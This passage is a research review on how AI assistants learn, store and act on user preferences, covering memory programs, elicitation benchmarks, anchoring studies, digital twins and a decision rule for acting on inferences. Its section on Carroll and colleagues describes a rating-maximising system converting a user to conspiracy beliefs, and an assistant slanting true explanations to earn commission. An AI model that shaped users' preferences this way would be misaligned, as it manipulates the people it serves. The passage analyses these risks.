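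1. It compares each message with the topics it already knows. A message unlike any of them starts a new topic. If the message resembles a topic and mentions mostly the same things, the program treats it as a continuation. If it resembles a topic but mentions different things, the program treats it as a possible change.
2. It collects possible changes until it has a set number, so that one ambiguous remark does not trigger an update.
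3. A language model compares the collected messages with older facts and writes a record for each change it finds.
4. When the person asks something, the program retrieves relevant facts and then follows the change records attached to them. It continues from one record to the next as long as each is relevant enough to the question and to the changes before it.

The last step matters because a request often gives no hint of the change. Someone who asks how to get to Milan will probably not mention their back. A search for text similar to the request might find "takes night trains", and the record attached to that entry then leads to the injury.

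The test used PersonaMem, a forerunner of PersonaMem-v3, with histories of about 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly, with the best of seven comparison methods beside them:

| Model and history | *TRANSMEM* | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 32,000 tokens | 56.8 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, 128,000 tokens | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 32,000 tokens | 69.3 | 64.4 |
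| Qwen3.5-27B, 128,000 tokens | 64.7 | 61.6 |

The program had the best overall score in every setting. Its most consistent gains were on questions that applied what the assistant knew to a new situation, where it led in all four settings. Results were mixed on questions about changing preferences, where its design would suggest the largest gains. On questions about how a preference had evolved, it led the best alternative by about one point in three settings and trailed by three points in the other. On questions about the person's latest preference, using the shorter histories, the smaller model scored 59% with the program and 71% with a rival program, while the larger model scored 82% against 71%.

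Having the larger model read the complete history gave better results than any memory program on how and why preferences had changed. Reading it all takes a lot of computation once months of conversation have accumulated.

The first step of the program is also likely to miss some changes in preference, possibly including the most plainly stated ones. "I'll fly to Milan from now on" introduces flights and Milan into a topic about trains, so the program should flag it as a possible change. "I've had enough of night trains" mentions only night trains, which the topic already contains, so the program's rule would treat it as a continuation and add it to memory as another fact about night trains.

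## Helping people who have not yet formed a preference: CoPref

Memory programs and clarifying questions both depend on the person already having a preference. People in the GATE interviews could say whether they liked health articles, but someone who has never ridden a road bicycle probably can't say which gears they want.

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) criticise most assistants, and most tests of assistants, for assuming that the user is an expert who can state every preference when asked. In their example, someone buying hiking boots for the first time can give a size, a price and a colour, but may not know that boots come in narrow and wide fits, or that tread depth affects where it is safe to walk. Asking about tread depth gets no useful answer. For the same reason, the buyer can't recognise the right boots in a final list of five.

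*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011) already pointed out that some efficient elicitation methods work only if people know the options well enough to answer without seeing examples. Saracay and colleagues add CoPref, a model of which kind of help brings out which preference.

### What people can judge, and when

Economists divide the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. Buyers can judge search qualities, such as a bicycle's price, before choosing. They can judge experience qualities, such as the saddle's comfort after three hours, only after using the product. Credence qualities, such as whether the factory paid its workers fairly, are hard to judge even after years of use.

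Saracay and colleagues use these names for a slightly different question, which is what a person needs in order to have a preference. For a search feature, the person only needs to be asked. For an experience feature, they need to see examples. For a credence feature, they need an explanation, as most people would before choosing between viscose and lyocell fabric. A feature's type can vary from person to person.

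The change makes the idea usable in a chat, but examples convey less than experience does. A buyer who decides from a photograph that they like low handlebars may change their mind on the first long ride. And if a quality is hard to check even after purchase, the buyer has to trust the explanation.

### How a message changes what someone can say

At each turn *t*, a CoPref user has a set *S*ₜ of features on which they have formed a preference. The set starts small, and each message from the assistant can add to it:

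*S*ₜ₊₁ = *S*ₜ ∪ {features that the message covers in a way that suits their type}

| The assistant's action | Search feature | Experience feature | Credence feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a question | Adds it | No effect | No effect |
| Shows examples | Adds it | Adds it | No effect |
| Explains | Adds it | No effect | Adds it |

To check that people behave roughly like this, the researchers had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline and material, participants could answer a question, ask for examples, ask for an explanation or say they didn't care. Everyone asked for help at least once; 11 people asked for both examples and explanations, and 14 asked for only one of the two. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Gender was the only feature that had the same type for everyone.

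The researchers recruited a small, mostly young sample by word of mouth. They counted any written answer as a preference, though someone who has just requested an explanation may feel obliged to write something. They also didn't check whether the answers were the same a week later.

### Buying a first road bicycle

Suppose a woman wants her first road bicycle, for a hilly ride to work. She knows her height and her budget of 1,200 euros.

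An assistant that only asks questions gets those two answers easily. It then asks which gear ratios she wants, whether she prefers a racing or an endurance frame, and how much room she needs for wide tyres. She doesn't know about the gears, says "racing" because she would like to go fast, and says "normal" for the tyres. The assistant now has two real answers and two guesses that look just like them. It finds five bicycles that match her answers, and she takes the blue one without learning how gear ratios affect riding up steep hills.

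A CoPref user would have said they were unsure about all three features. Real people may guess instead, and an assistant with memory could store a guess as "prefers racing frames" and use it for years.

In the other version, the assistant learns her height, budget and route, then explains the gears. The lowest gear on one bicycle turns the wheel once for each turn of the pedals, while the lowest gear on another turns it 1.3 times, so the same hill takes about 30% more force on the second. Bicycles with an easy lowest gear often have bigger steps between gears, which some riders dislike on the flat. She says she wants the easy gear. The assistant shows her two bicycles, one with an upright riding position and one with a stretched one. She likes the look of the upright one, and the assistant suggests trying both before she pays.

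She can now tell the five bicycles apart, and the assistant has more useful preferences to remember. Her budget applies to this purchase, but her wish for easy gears could apply to her next bicycle too. Her preference for an upright position is the least certain, because riders often change their minds about it with practice. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that CoPref cannot represent such a change, since its users never forget or revise a preference once formed. A sensible note would include the date and the fact that she chose the position from pictures, before riding.

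*When and How to Ask* (July 2026) suggests a different order. In the study, people chose between possible replies from a recommendation system in eight prepared scenarios. They preferred questions about attributes early on, and preferred being shown items once they had clearer preferences. These choices show which replies people liked, but a novice may like a simple question about frame type and still be unable to answer it well.

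### What the benchmark found

Saracay and colleagues turned the model into a benchmark, CoShop, with 100 simulated users each for clothes, films and books. Each was based on a real person's records, and the hidden target was the last item that person had bought or had rated at least four stars out of five. The assistant had up to five turns, in which it could ask 20 questions and show 10 items. It then searched a catalogue of between 26,000 and 40,000 items and recommended five. The simulated user picked one, using only the preferences formed by then. These are the percentages of conversations in which the user ended up with the target:

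| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 46 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 35 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33 | 15 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 23 | 8 |

The main difficulty was learning the preferences, not searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all the preferences at the start and 27.6% when it had to learn them in conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when questions could bring out every preference and 27.7% when some preferences needed examples or explanations.

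With every model, the typical conversation contained no explanation, even though the instructions summarised the theory, so the credence preferences stayed unformed. The instructions also included a reminder that the user's attention was limited, which may have discouraged the models from explaining. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine questions, and a fifth of its questions asked the user to confirm something they had already said.

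The models showed examples but described them incompletely. When the researchers replaced those descriptions with full lists of features, GPT-4.1 mini's average rose from 36% to 46%. A list of 77 features for each sweater would be too long for most shoppers, but the result shows that the missing details mattered. Both models tested with the person's purchase history scored lower in all three domains than they did without it, so an assistant with months of notes may still have to teach someone about a new subject.

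All five models have since been superseded. The simulated users are also odd in some ways. The researchers assigned types by comparing each person's past purchases with the catalogue, so an author's name counts as a credence feature for every reader, even though people can have a favourite author without a technical explanation. Each user is also supposed to want every listed feature of the target, which means about 88 preferences for a film.

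A larger limitation is that the target is fixed from the start, so the assistant can help the user discover what the hidden item implies but can't change what the user will want. CoPref stands for "co-constructed preferences", yet its users uncover existing answers, which the psychology the paper draws on suggests people often don't have.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews evidence that people often form preferences in the course of being asked about them. One experiment took place on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents. People chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each:

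- The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But of those who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price in money draws attention to the amounts at stake, while choosing draws more attention to the chances of winning. When he and his colleagues used prizes such as cinema passes instead of money, these reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

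Two economists drew up 13 objections to the effect, designed an experiment to meet them, and still found it. Others eventually eliminated it in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Few people buying a first bicycle face those conditions. Slovic applies the idea to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, so it is less relevant to someone who has ordered the same coffee for ten years.

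In Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), the question itself supplied the preference's starting point. Fifty-five business students looked at six products and wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. They said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then gave the most they would pay. Some of these answers led to real purchases. The table compares students whose numbers were in the lowest and highest fifths:

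| Average most they would pay | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Students with high numbers offered about three times as much as those with low numbers, although the numbers had nothing to do with the products. Yet the students' relative prices were consistent, with over 95% valuing the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one.

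Ariely and colleagues explain how both can be true. Suppose someone would accept any price from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Asked about $25 for the average wine, she happens to say yes. To stay consistent, she must then value the rare wine at more than $25, so her chance answer to the first question constrains her later answers.

The first number also continued to influence people's answers after they had considered later ones. In another experiment, students heard three unpleasant sounds. After each one, they considered a suggested payment for hearing it again, then named the payment they would need. Students given suggestions of 10, 50 and then 90 cents asked for an average of 45 cents for the last sound, while those given the reverse order asked for 63 cents, even though their most recent suggestion was only 10 cents.

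Later studies disagree about the size of the effect. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in the Data Colada post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that another reported failure to replicate the original result was consistent with it. Maniadis, in *Anchoring in economics*, pooled 53 studies of prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early work. An assistant should therefore not expect an arbitrary number to triple what someone will pay.

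### Why consistent answers are not enough

Even a modest effect undermines a common way of checking an inferred preference, which is to see whether the person's answers are consistent. A person may give the same answer twice, or rank a dozen options without contradicting herself, because she remembers her first answer and wants to stick to it, not because she had the preference all along.

If an assistant starts by asking the new cyclist whether she would pay 2,000 euros, she may give sensible answers about lighter frames and better brakes, all around that price. If it had started at 600 euros, she might have given equally sensible answers around a lower price. You couldn't tell from either set of answers that the opening figure had influenced her. An assistant that stored the figure and repeated it at her next purchase could strengthen that influence.

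A better check is for the assistant to ask again in a different way. It could wait a few weeks, begin with a different example, or ask for a choice instead of a price. If the answers are consistent, they are more likely to reflect a stable preference. Rankings also seem safer to rely on than amounts. Ariely and colleagues found that the starting number changed how much people demanded to be paid for hearing an unpleasant sound, but not where they ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus.

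A newly formed preference can still have value. The cyclist had no view about gears until the assistant explained them, but she has good reason to want an easy one because she knows the hill.

### Helping or steering

An assistant that helps someone form a preference can also influence which one they form. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which the way a person judges outcomes can change, including as a result of the system's actions.

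In the simplest example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates every later exposure at +100. The total is positive from the third exposure on, so a system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him, even if nobody intends it. Bob ends up satisfied with an outcome he would have objected to at the start.

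The difficulty is deciding which Bob should be the judge. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a flaw in each. Five of them are:

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The system can hold people to views they would outgrow |
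| The judgment they would have reached without the system | The system gives up on helping them reach a better one |
| Every version of the person, each of whom must be no worse off than if the system did nothing | Often, only doing nothing qualifies |

If we judged the bicycle assistant by the customer's preferences at the end, it could succeed by praising whatever the shop wanted to sell until she was glad to have bought it. Her preferences at the start don't work as a standard either, because she had no opinion about gears then.

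If the assistant explains nothing, the cyclist still has to choose, and she will go by the colour, the brand or the salesman. Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences someone if their preferences develop differently from how they would have developed without it. By this definition, explaining the gears is influence and silence is not, which may make silence seem safer. But their paper warns against favouring inaction, and notes that beneficial influence is the whole point of a teaching or therapy program. It also argues that most systems will affect people's preferences whether or not their designers take this into account.

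A shopping assistant can't really avoid influencing the choice, because it has to list some bicycle first and leave some details out. This is a good reply to the demand that it stay silent, but it doesn't justify every explanation. An assistant that earns a commission could say only true things and still favor the more expensive bicycle, by mentioning hills only when that bicycle has the easier gears.

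Doctors face the same problem. According to Slovic, the philosopher MacLean argues that doctors who explain treatments are helping to construct their patients' preferences, and should do so consciously but without dominating them. MacLean offers no simple rules for this. It would at least help if an assistant explained the drawback along with the benefit, as with the steps between gears, before recommending anything. Credence qualities need the most care, because the buyer may never find out that the explanation was slanted.

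### When the stated preferences leave the decision open

An assistant can also avoid some of this influence by recognising when a missing preference makes no difference. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, published in October, tested whether models can do so. Their rule has three parts:

- If one option is acceptable whichever way the unknown preference turns out, the model should act.
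- If every possibility has a workable option but no single option suits them all, it should ask.
- If no option meets the requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

If the cyclist wants a new bicycle with disc brakes for 200 euros and the shop has none, the assistant should suggest a higher budget or different brakes rather than ask another question about her tastes.

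The test had 4,320 puzzles about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. Each puzzle was paired with another that involved the same kind of uncertainty, but only one of the two required the model to ask or propose a change. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of puzzles, but got both puzzles right in only 85.6% of pairs.

GPT-6 Astra made 303 of its 321 errors on puzzles that called for action. It got 14% of those puzzles wrong and under 1% of the others. Claude 5 Sonnet showed the same pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors on puzzles that called for action.

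This looks like the opposite of the results from ATRBench and iPrefBench, where agents asked too little. The settings probably explain much of the difference. In these puzzles, the missing information is obvious, and the model has to choose from a short list of responses that includes asking. Nothing shows the agent that information is missing in ordinary tasks, and it can carry on without asking.

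More detailed instructions also improved the models' decisions. On half of the puzzles, Li and colleagues spelled out exactly what each kind of response had to contain, and GPT-6 Astra's share of correct decisions rose from 92.6% to 94.6%. When they also required supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference, it rose to 97.6%. Claude 5 Sonnet's share rose from 85.7% to 90.6% and then 94.2%. An assistant could likewise work out what it would do under each possible answer before it asks a question.

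In the puzzles, the missing preference already exists and asking will reveal it. When a new cyclist has no view on riding position, the assistant may have to show or explain something before asking. But if a bicycle's handlebars adjust so that it would suit her in either position, the assistant can recommend it and let her form that preference by riding.

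## Predicting a person's answers after a two-hour interview

Asking someone the same question again after a few weeks helps show whether a stated preference is stable. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for two hours. A language model then used each transcript to predict how that person would answer surveys and play games for money. The participants did the surveys and games themselves and repeated them two weeks later, so the researchers could compare the model's errors with the participants' own inconsistency.

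### From a life story to an agent

The interviewer used a script that sociologists had written for the American Voices Project. It ranged from people's life stories to their views on issues such as policing, and it allotted time to each question. The interviewer asked each scripted question word for word and transcribed the spoken reply. A language model then chose whether to ask a follow-up question or move on. To help it choose, a separate step kept a running summary of what the person had said and what it implied. If someone mentioned giving up a job to look after a parent, for example, the interviewer could ask about that before returning to the script.

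GATE's interviewer chose its questions to suit the predictions it would have to make. Park and colleagues instead used a script written for another purpose, so that the interview would not be tailored to their tests. The script shared some topics with the survey but did not cover personality scales or economic games.

The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To create each agent, the researchers put the person's whole transcript into GPT-4o's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They did no further training. In experiments with several steps, the agent also received short notes on what it had already seen and done.

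### Four tests and a retest

After the interview, the participants completed four sets of tasks, and so did their agents:

- 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour
- a 44-item questionnaire that measures five personality traits, such as extraversion
- five economic games, in which people divided money with others or decided whether to trust them, for a bonus of up to $10
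- five published experiments, including one on whether people judge a harm more severely when they think someone intended it

Two weeks later the participants repeated everything except the interview. For the survey, the researchers then calculated

normalized accuracy = (share of the person's first answers that the agent matched) / (share of those answers that the person repeated)

For the other tests they used correlations in place of shares. These are the results:

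| Test | Agent against person | Person against self, two weeks later | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social survey, exact matches | 68.85% | 81.25% | 0.85 |
| Personality traits, correlation | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Economic games, correlation | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Experiments, correlation of effect sizes | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The personality ratio is slightly lower than 0.78 / 0.95 because the researchers calculated a ratio for each person and then averaged those ratios. The last row concerns the average effect of each experiment across the whole sample, so it doesn't measure how well an agent predicted any one person.

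### What a ratio of 0.85 means

The 85% became the study's best-known result, and it is easy to misread. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which proposes a way of studying AI copies of individual people, explains that it is not a raw rate of agreement. The average agent matched about 122 of the 177 survey answers and got 55 wrong, while the average person repeated about 144 of their own and changed 33.

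Dividing by self-agreement changes the score most when people are least consistent. Suppose someone's second answer to a yes-or-no question matches the first only half the time. An agent that tosses a coin will also match the first answer half the time, so its ratio will be a perfect 1.0.

The ratio also includes answers the agent could get right by guessing. Park and colleagues estimate that random guessing would get 27% of the survey answers right. Subtracting this from both figures gives (68.85 − 27.03) / (81.25 − 27.03), or 77%, so the agent improved on guessing by 77% as much as the person's own earlier answers did. Their estimate for guessing is one divided by the average number of options, 3.7. That is a little too low when some questions have two options and others have many more, so 77% is probably too high.

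People's agreement with themselves is often described as a ceiling on prediction, but a good predictor can exceed it. Take two invented people who both repeat 82% of their answers to yes-or-no questions:

| | Repeats own answer | Best possible prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the usual answer 90% of the time, on every question | 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% | 90% |
| Has a fixed answer to 64% of questions and tosses a coin on the rest | 0.64 + 0.36 × ½ = 82% | 82% |

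The first person has a view on everything and sometimes slips. A predictor that always names their usual answer is right 90% of the time, for a ratio of 1.1. For the second person it can't do better than 82%, because they have no settled answer to a third of the questions. The retest gives the same result for both people. But an assistant could learn the first person's preferences by asking several times, while asking the second person again about the unsettled third wouldn't help.

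### Where the interview helped

For comparison, the researchers built some agents from four facts about each person (age, gender, race and political ideology) and others from a paragraph the person had written about themselves. On the survey, the four-fact agents scored 0.71 and the paragraph agents 0.70, compared with 0.85 for the interview agents. Multiplying 0.71 by the average self-agreement gives roughly 58% raw accuracy, so the interview agents got about 20 more of the 177 answers right than the four-fact agents did. The interview also narrowed the accuracy gap between the political groups the agents predicted best and worst, from 12.4 percentage points with the four facts to 7.9.

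On personality, the interview scored 0.80, the paragraph 0.75 and the four facts 0.55. Most people could write such a paragraph in a few minutes, and the two-hour interview scored only 0.05 higher.

In the economic games, the only tests in which participants' answers affected their pay, the three kinds of agent did not differ significantly in the size of their errors. Agents given a person's life story were not clearly more accurate than agents given the person's age, gender, race and politics.

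The 0.98 correlation overstates how closely the agents matched the participants in the experiments. Both groups reproduced the same four of the five effects, but the effects were all larger among the agents. In a study of power and trust, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations among people and 2.97 among agents. The correlation also depends heavily on one experiment whose effect was very large in both groups. The published effect sizes for the other four experiments give a correlation of about 0.75.

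The survey ratio fell only to 0.79 when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, and was 0.83 when they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary of its facts. Short notes therefore kept most of the useful information, at least for predicting survey answers, which is relevant to what an assistant should store. The researchers also built agents for 100 of the participants from their answers to the other survey questions, the personality items and the games. These agents did worse than those given either shortened version of the interview, with a ratio of 0.76.

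Park and colleagues have since revised the study. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that a version available by June 2026 gave scores of 0.83 for interviews alone, 0.86 for interviews and surveys together, and 0.74 for demographic facts, which narrowed the interview's lead over demographics from 14 points to 9. In a later revision, the team reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled something in the interview, which addresses the concern that agents had merely looked up their answers. They also warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth using to predict choices about exercise. These revisions use new models on the same 1,052 people, so they do not replicate the study with a new sample. Three members of the team founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, after designing the study and collecting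 the data.

### Digital twins and new questions

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, created a public dataset for the same purpose. It covers 2,058 Americans who answered about 500 questions over three sessions in early 2025, then answered some of them again in a fourth. A digital twin, here a language model given one person's answers, had to predict that person's answers to questions the researchers had held back. The held-back questions were mostly classic experiments on judgment, plus a test of whether people would buy each of 40 products at various prices.

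The twins' average accuracy was 71.72%, and the participants' agreement with themselves was 81.72%, a ratio of about 88%. That ratio is higher than Park's, but accuracy here gave partial credit for near misses, so random guessing scored 59.17% and would have a ratio of 72%. The twins closed (71.72 − 59.17) / (81.72 − 59.17), or 56%, of the gap between random guessing and the participants' agreement with themselves.

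The twins made some systematic mistakes. One question was whether to take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, set a harder test. They invited the same participants to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Many of the questions were new, so the model was less likely to have read about the typical results. Each twin received all of its person's earlier answers, and the researchers compared it with the same model given less:

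| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The question and 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The question and all earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Predictions based on hundreds of a person's answers were 0.002 more accurate than those based on demographic facts, a difference that was not statistically significant. A model given no information about the person achieved 88% of the twins' improvement over random answers. An assistant with months of notes could likewise seem well informed about a person just by predicting the answer most people would give.

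The correlation did improve, and Peng and colleagues explain how it can do so without better accuracy. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographic facts might predict 3 for both, while their twins predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but the twins put the two people in the right order. The order would be enough for choosing whom to ask about night trains, but less useful for estimating how much extra one of them would pay for a private cabin.

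Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues, partly because they correlated each person's answers with the agent's across questions. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and correlated across people. If nearly everyone scores higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, an agent that gives everybody the same typical scores will do well on the first measure but show no correlation on the second. The second measure is therefore a better guide to what an assistant has learned about a particular user.

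Participants' inconsistency explains only a little of the low correlation. If, for example, people's answers to a question correlated at 0.6 with their own answers two weeks later, a perfect predictor of their stable views would correlate with any one set of answers at √0.6, or about 0.77, well above the twins' average of 0.20.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to the demographics-only model's answers than to those of the people the twins represented. The twins did worse on subjects where some answers sound more respectable than others, and they underreported how much people used Netflix and TikTok. Someone who relied on a twin to choose what to watch might get serious films too often.

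The approach may still work better than these results suggest. Peng and colleagues built their twins from questionnaires, which were less useful than interviews in Park's comparison. The new studies covered subjects as different as privacy and luxury goods, and a person's 500 earlier answers may have had no bearing on many of them. The researchers also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 with randomness turned off produced the best correlation, 0.232. Stronger models have been released since then.

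### Inferring preferences from a month of daily life

An assistant would rarely get a two-hour interview, but it might see a month of someone's activities. *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested what models can infer from such a record. Its benchmark, JARVIS-Bench, appeared in November 2026 and follows 42 people who logged their meals, work, shopping, exercise and other activities for 28 to 44 days. They also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about preferences they might never have put into words, and models had to predict which of the four options they chose.

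Across 54 models, accuracy averaged 34.8% with no information about the person and 47.2% with the full activity record. Adding a written profile raised it another 3.5 points. The best result from the record alone was 55.0%. GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2% when it also received a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers, but an assistant in ordinary use would not have that summary.

Language models invented about half of the roughly 440 events in each record to fill gaps in the logs, working from a summary of the same survey answers that the test asks about. If someone's answers suggested a dislike of crowds, for instance, the models might add a trip to the shops early on a weekday. They never state the preference in the record, but they add evidence for it that real events would seldom provide.

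Zhang and colleagues tested how much the synthetic events mattered by removing them for four models. Accuracy with the activity record fell by 2 to 11 points. The average gain from the record was 12.4 points, so for some models the synthetic events may account for most of the gain. But removing them also halves the evidence, and a longer real record might make up some of the loss. The researchers excluded eight other people who did not confirm that a sample of the synthetic events was true to them, so the remaining records probably make the method look more faithful than it usually is.

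In another test, three sizes of GPT-5 lost an average of 12.8 points on questions about leisure when the researchers removed all leisure events from the record. Given those events and little else, they scored 20.8 points higher than with no record. Leisure events are evidently useful for predicting leisure preferences, but these results are little help in deciding whether those preferences extend to work or travel.

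JARVIS-Bench has no retest, so it treats each participant's answers as 100% correct. But people asked to name a preference they have never considered may be especially likely to answer differently next time. If participants would have repeated 81% of their answers, as in Park's survey, then a score of 73.2% would be about nine-tenths of the rate at which they matched their own answers. Without a retest, nobody can tell how many of the models' errors were about preferences the person actually had.

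### From survey answers to choices

An assistant that acts on a prediction spends the person's money or time, unlike one that only predicts survey answers. It also usually has to get several things right at once. If it predicted three independent preferences for a booking with the 69% accuracy of Park's agents, it would get all three right about a third of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Of the tests in Park's study, the economic games come closest to real choices, but they involve sharing money with other people, which may have little to do with how someone likes to travel.

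The 85% also does not measure how well an agent would predict the same person's answers months later. Park and colleagues scored the agents against the answers people gave in the first round, soon after the interview. They used the second round, two weeks later, only to measure how consistently people repeated their own answers, and divided the agents' accuracy by that consistency. Two weeks is also a short time for people's answers to change. The later revision compared participants' consistency on 131 of the survey questions with that of an American panel asked the same questions at two-year intervals, and the participants were more consistent on 108 of them.

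A retest after two weeks can reveal an answer given on a whim, but not one based on a short-term intent that still holds. The guest travelling to the wedding in Vienna would truthfully give the same answer if asked twice in March.

It is useful to know where people contradict themselves, but an average like 81% doesn't show which questions they answered inconsistently. An assistant would need to know how consistent a person is on each preference. If someone has said yes to an early start one month and no the next, with no change in circumstances to explain it, a longer interview may not settle which they prefer. The assistant would do better to show both an early and a later departure and let the person pick.

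## When an inferred preference is enough to act on

An assistant that makes bookings, buys things and replies to messages for someone cannot present the options at every step. It sometimes has to act on what it has inferred about the person, so it needs a rule for when an inference is good enough.

Let *p* be the chance that the inferred preference is right for the task at hand, *L* the loss if the assistant acts on it and is wrong, and *c* the cost of asking. By the value-of-information rule, the assistant should act without asking when

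(1 − *p*) × *L* < *c*

For a remembered preference, *p* has two parts:

*p* = (chance the inference was correct) × (chance the preference still holds)

Suppose an assistant concluded in March, with 95% confidence, that a woman prefers aisle seats, and there is an 85% chance that she still prefers them in October. Then *p* is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81, and the chance of being wrong is about 0.19. Suppose also that answering a question costs her the equivalent of 0.50 euros. If a wrong seat would cost her the equivalent of 2 euros, the expected loss from acting is about 0.39 euros, which is less than the cost of asking, so the assistant should book the aisle. If the mistake would cost her 100 euros, the expected loss is about 19 euros, and the assistant should ask.

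With these figures, the break-even loss is about 2.60 euros. If a mistake would cost 100 euros, the assistant would have to be 99.5% sure to act without asking, so both parts of *p* would have to be close to 1. Doubt about scope lowers *p* further. If there is only a 90% chance that her preference covers overnight flights as well as short ones, *p* falls to 0.73, and asking is worthwhile even to avoid the 2-euro mistake.

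The rule assumes that the person is available and that the assistant knows the size of the loss. It also assumes that her answer is reliable, although people often contradict themselves within two weeks. If her answer is right with probability *r*, asking still leaves an expected loss of (1 − *r*) × *L*, and the assistant should act when

(*r* − *p*) × *L* < *c*

If *r* is 0.9, the break-even loss rises to about 5.40 euros. When the loss is 100 euros, the assistant should still ask, but the expected loss after she answers would still be 10 euros. Showing her the actual booking before paying would be better.

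Making an action reversible lowers *L*, but only if the person notices the mistake. Suppose she can cancel the 100-euro booking for 2 euros and notices an error nine times in ten. The average loss from an error is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.80 euros, which is still too high for the assistant to act without asking. She would have to notice more than 99% of errors before the assistant could safely skip the question.

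### Letting people correct what a system infers

An assistant could try to raise *p* by showing people what it has inferred and letting them correct it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this with 899 people.

They start from the difficulty that two options usually differ in many ways at once. In their example, a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably wanted small classes, not a name that comes earlier in the alphabet. A person would dismiss the alphabet immediately, but a standard statistical model may give it as much credit as any other difference. Their method has a language model supply the missing common sense:

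1. A program picks pairs of options, and the language model writes reasons for choosing each one.
2. The model condenses the reasons into a short list of dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. For films, "emotional depth" runs from *Meet the Spartans* to *The Color Purple*.
3. The model compares pairs of options on each dimension, and the program turns these judgments into scores.
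4. The program looks for each dimension in the 4,096 numbers that represent an option's description, so that it can place any option on it.

A person's preferences then consist of ten weights, one for each dimension, and the system can describe each weight in words.

In one experiment, 449 people chose between two films 20 times. In the other, 450 people judged which of two responses to a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. A third of each group only made choices. Another third also saw three inferences after each choice, such as a liking for emotional depth, and could affirm or remove each one. The rest could adjust each inference on a five-step scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love".

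The system fitted the weights *θ* by making this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log P(each choice | *θ*) + (*λ*/2)‖*θ*‖² + (*μ*/2)‖*θ* − *θ̄*‖²

The first term rewards weights that explain the choices, and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls them towards *θ̄*, the average of the person's feedback, with strength *μ*. In the affirm-or-remove version, a removed inference entered the average as zero. A person could therefore reject the inference that they liked action films, but couldn't tell the system that they disliked them.

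Wojtowicz and colleagues measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the person's other choices. These are the changes in percentage points:

| What the researchers added | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, in place of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Affirming or removing inferences, on top of named dimensions | +4.5 | −0.7 |
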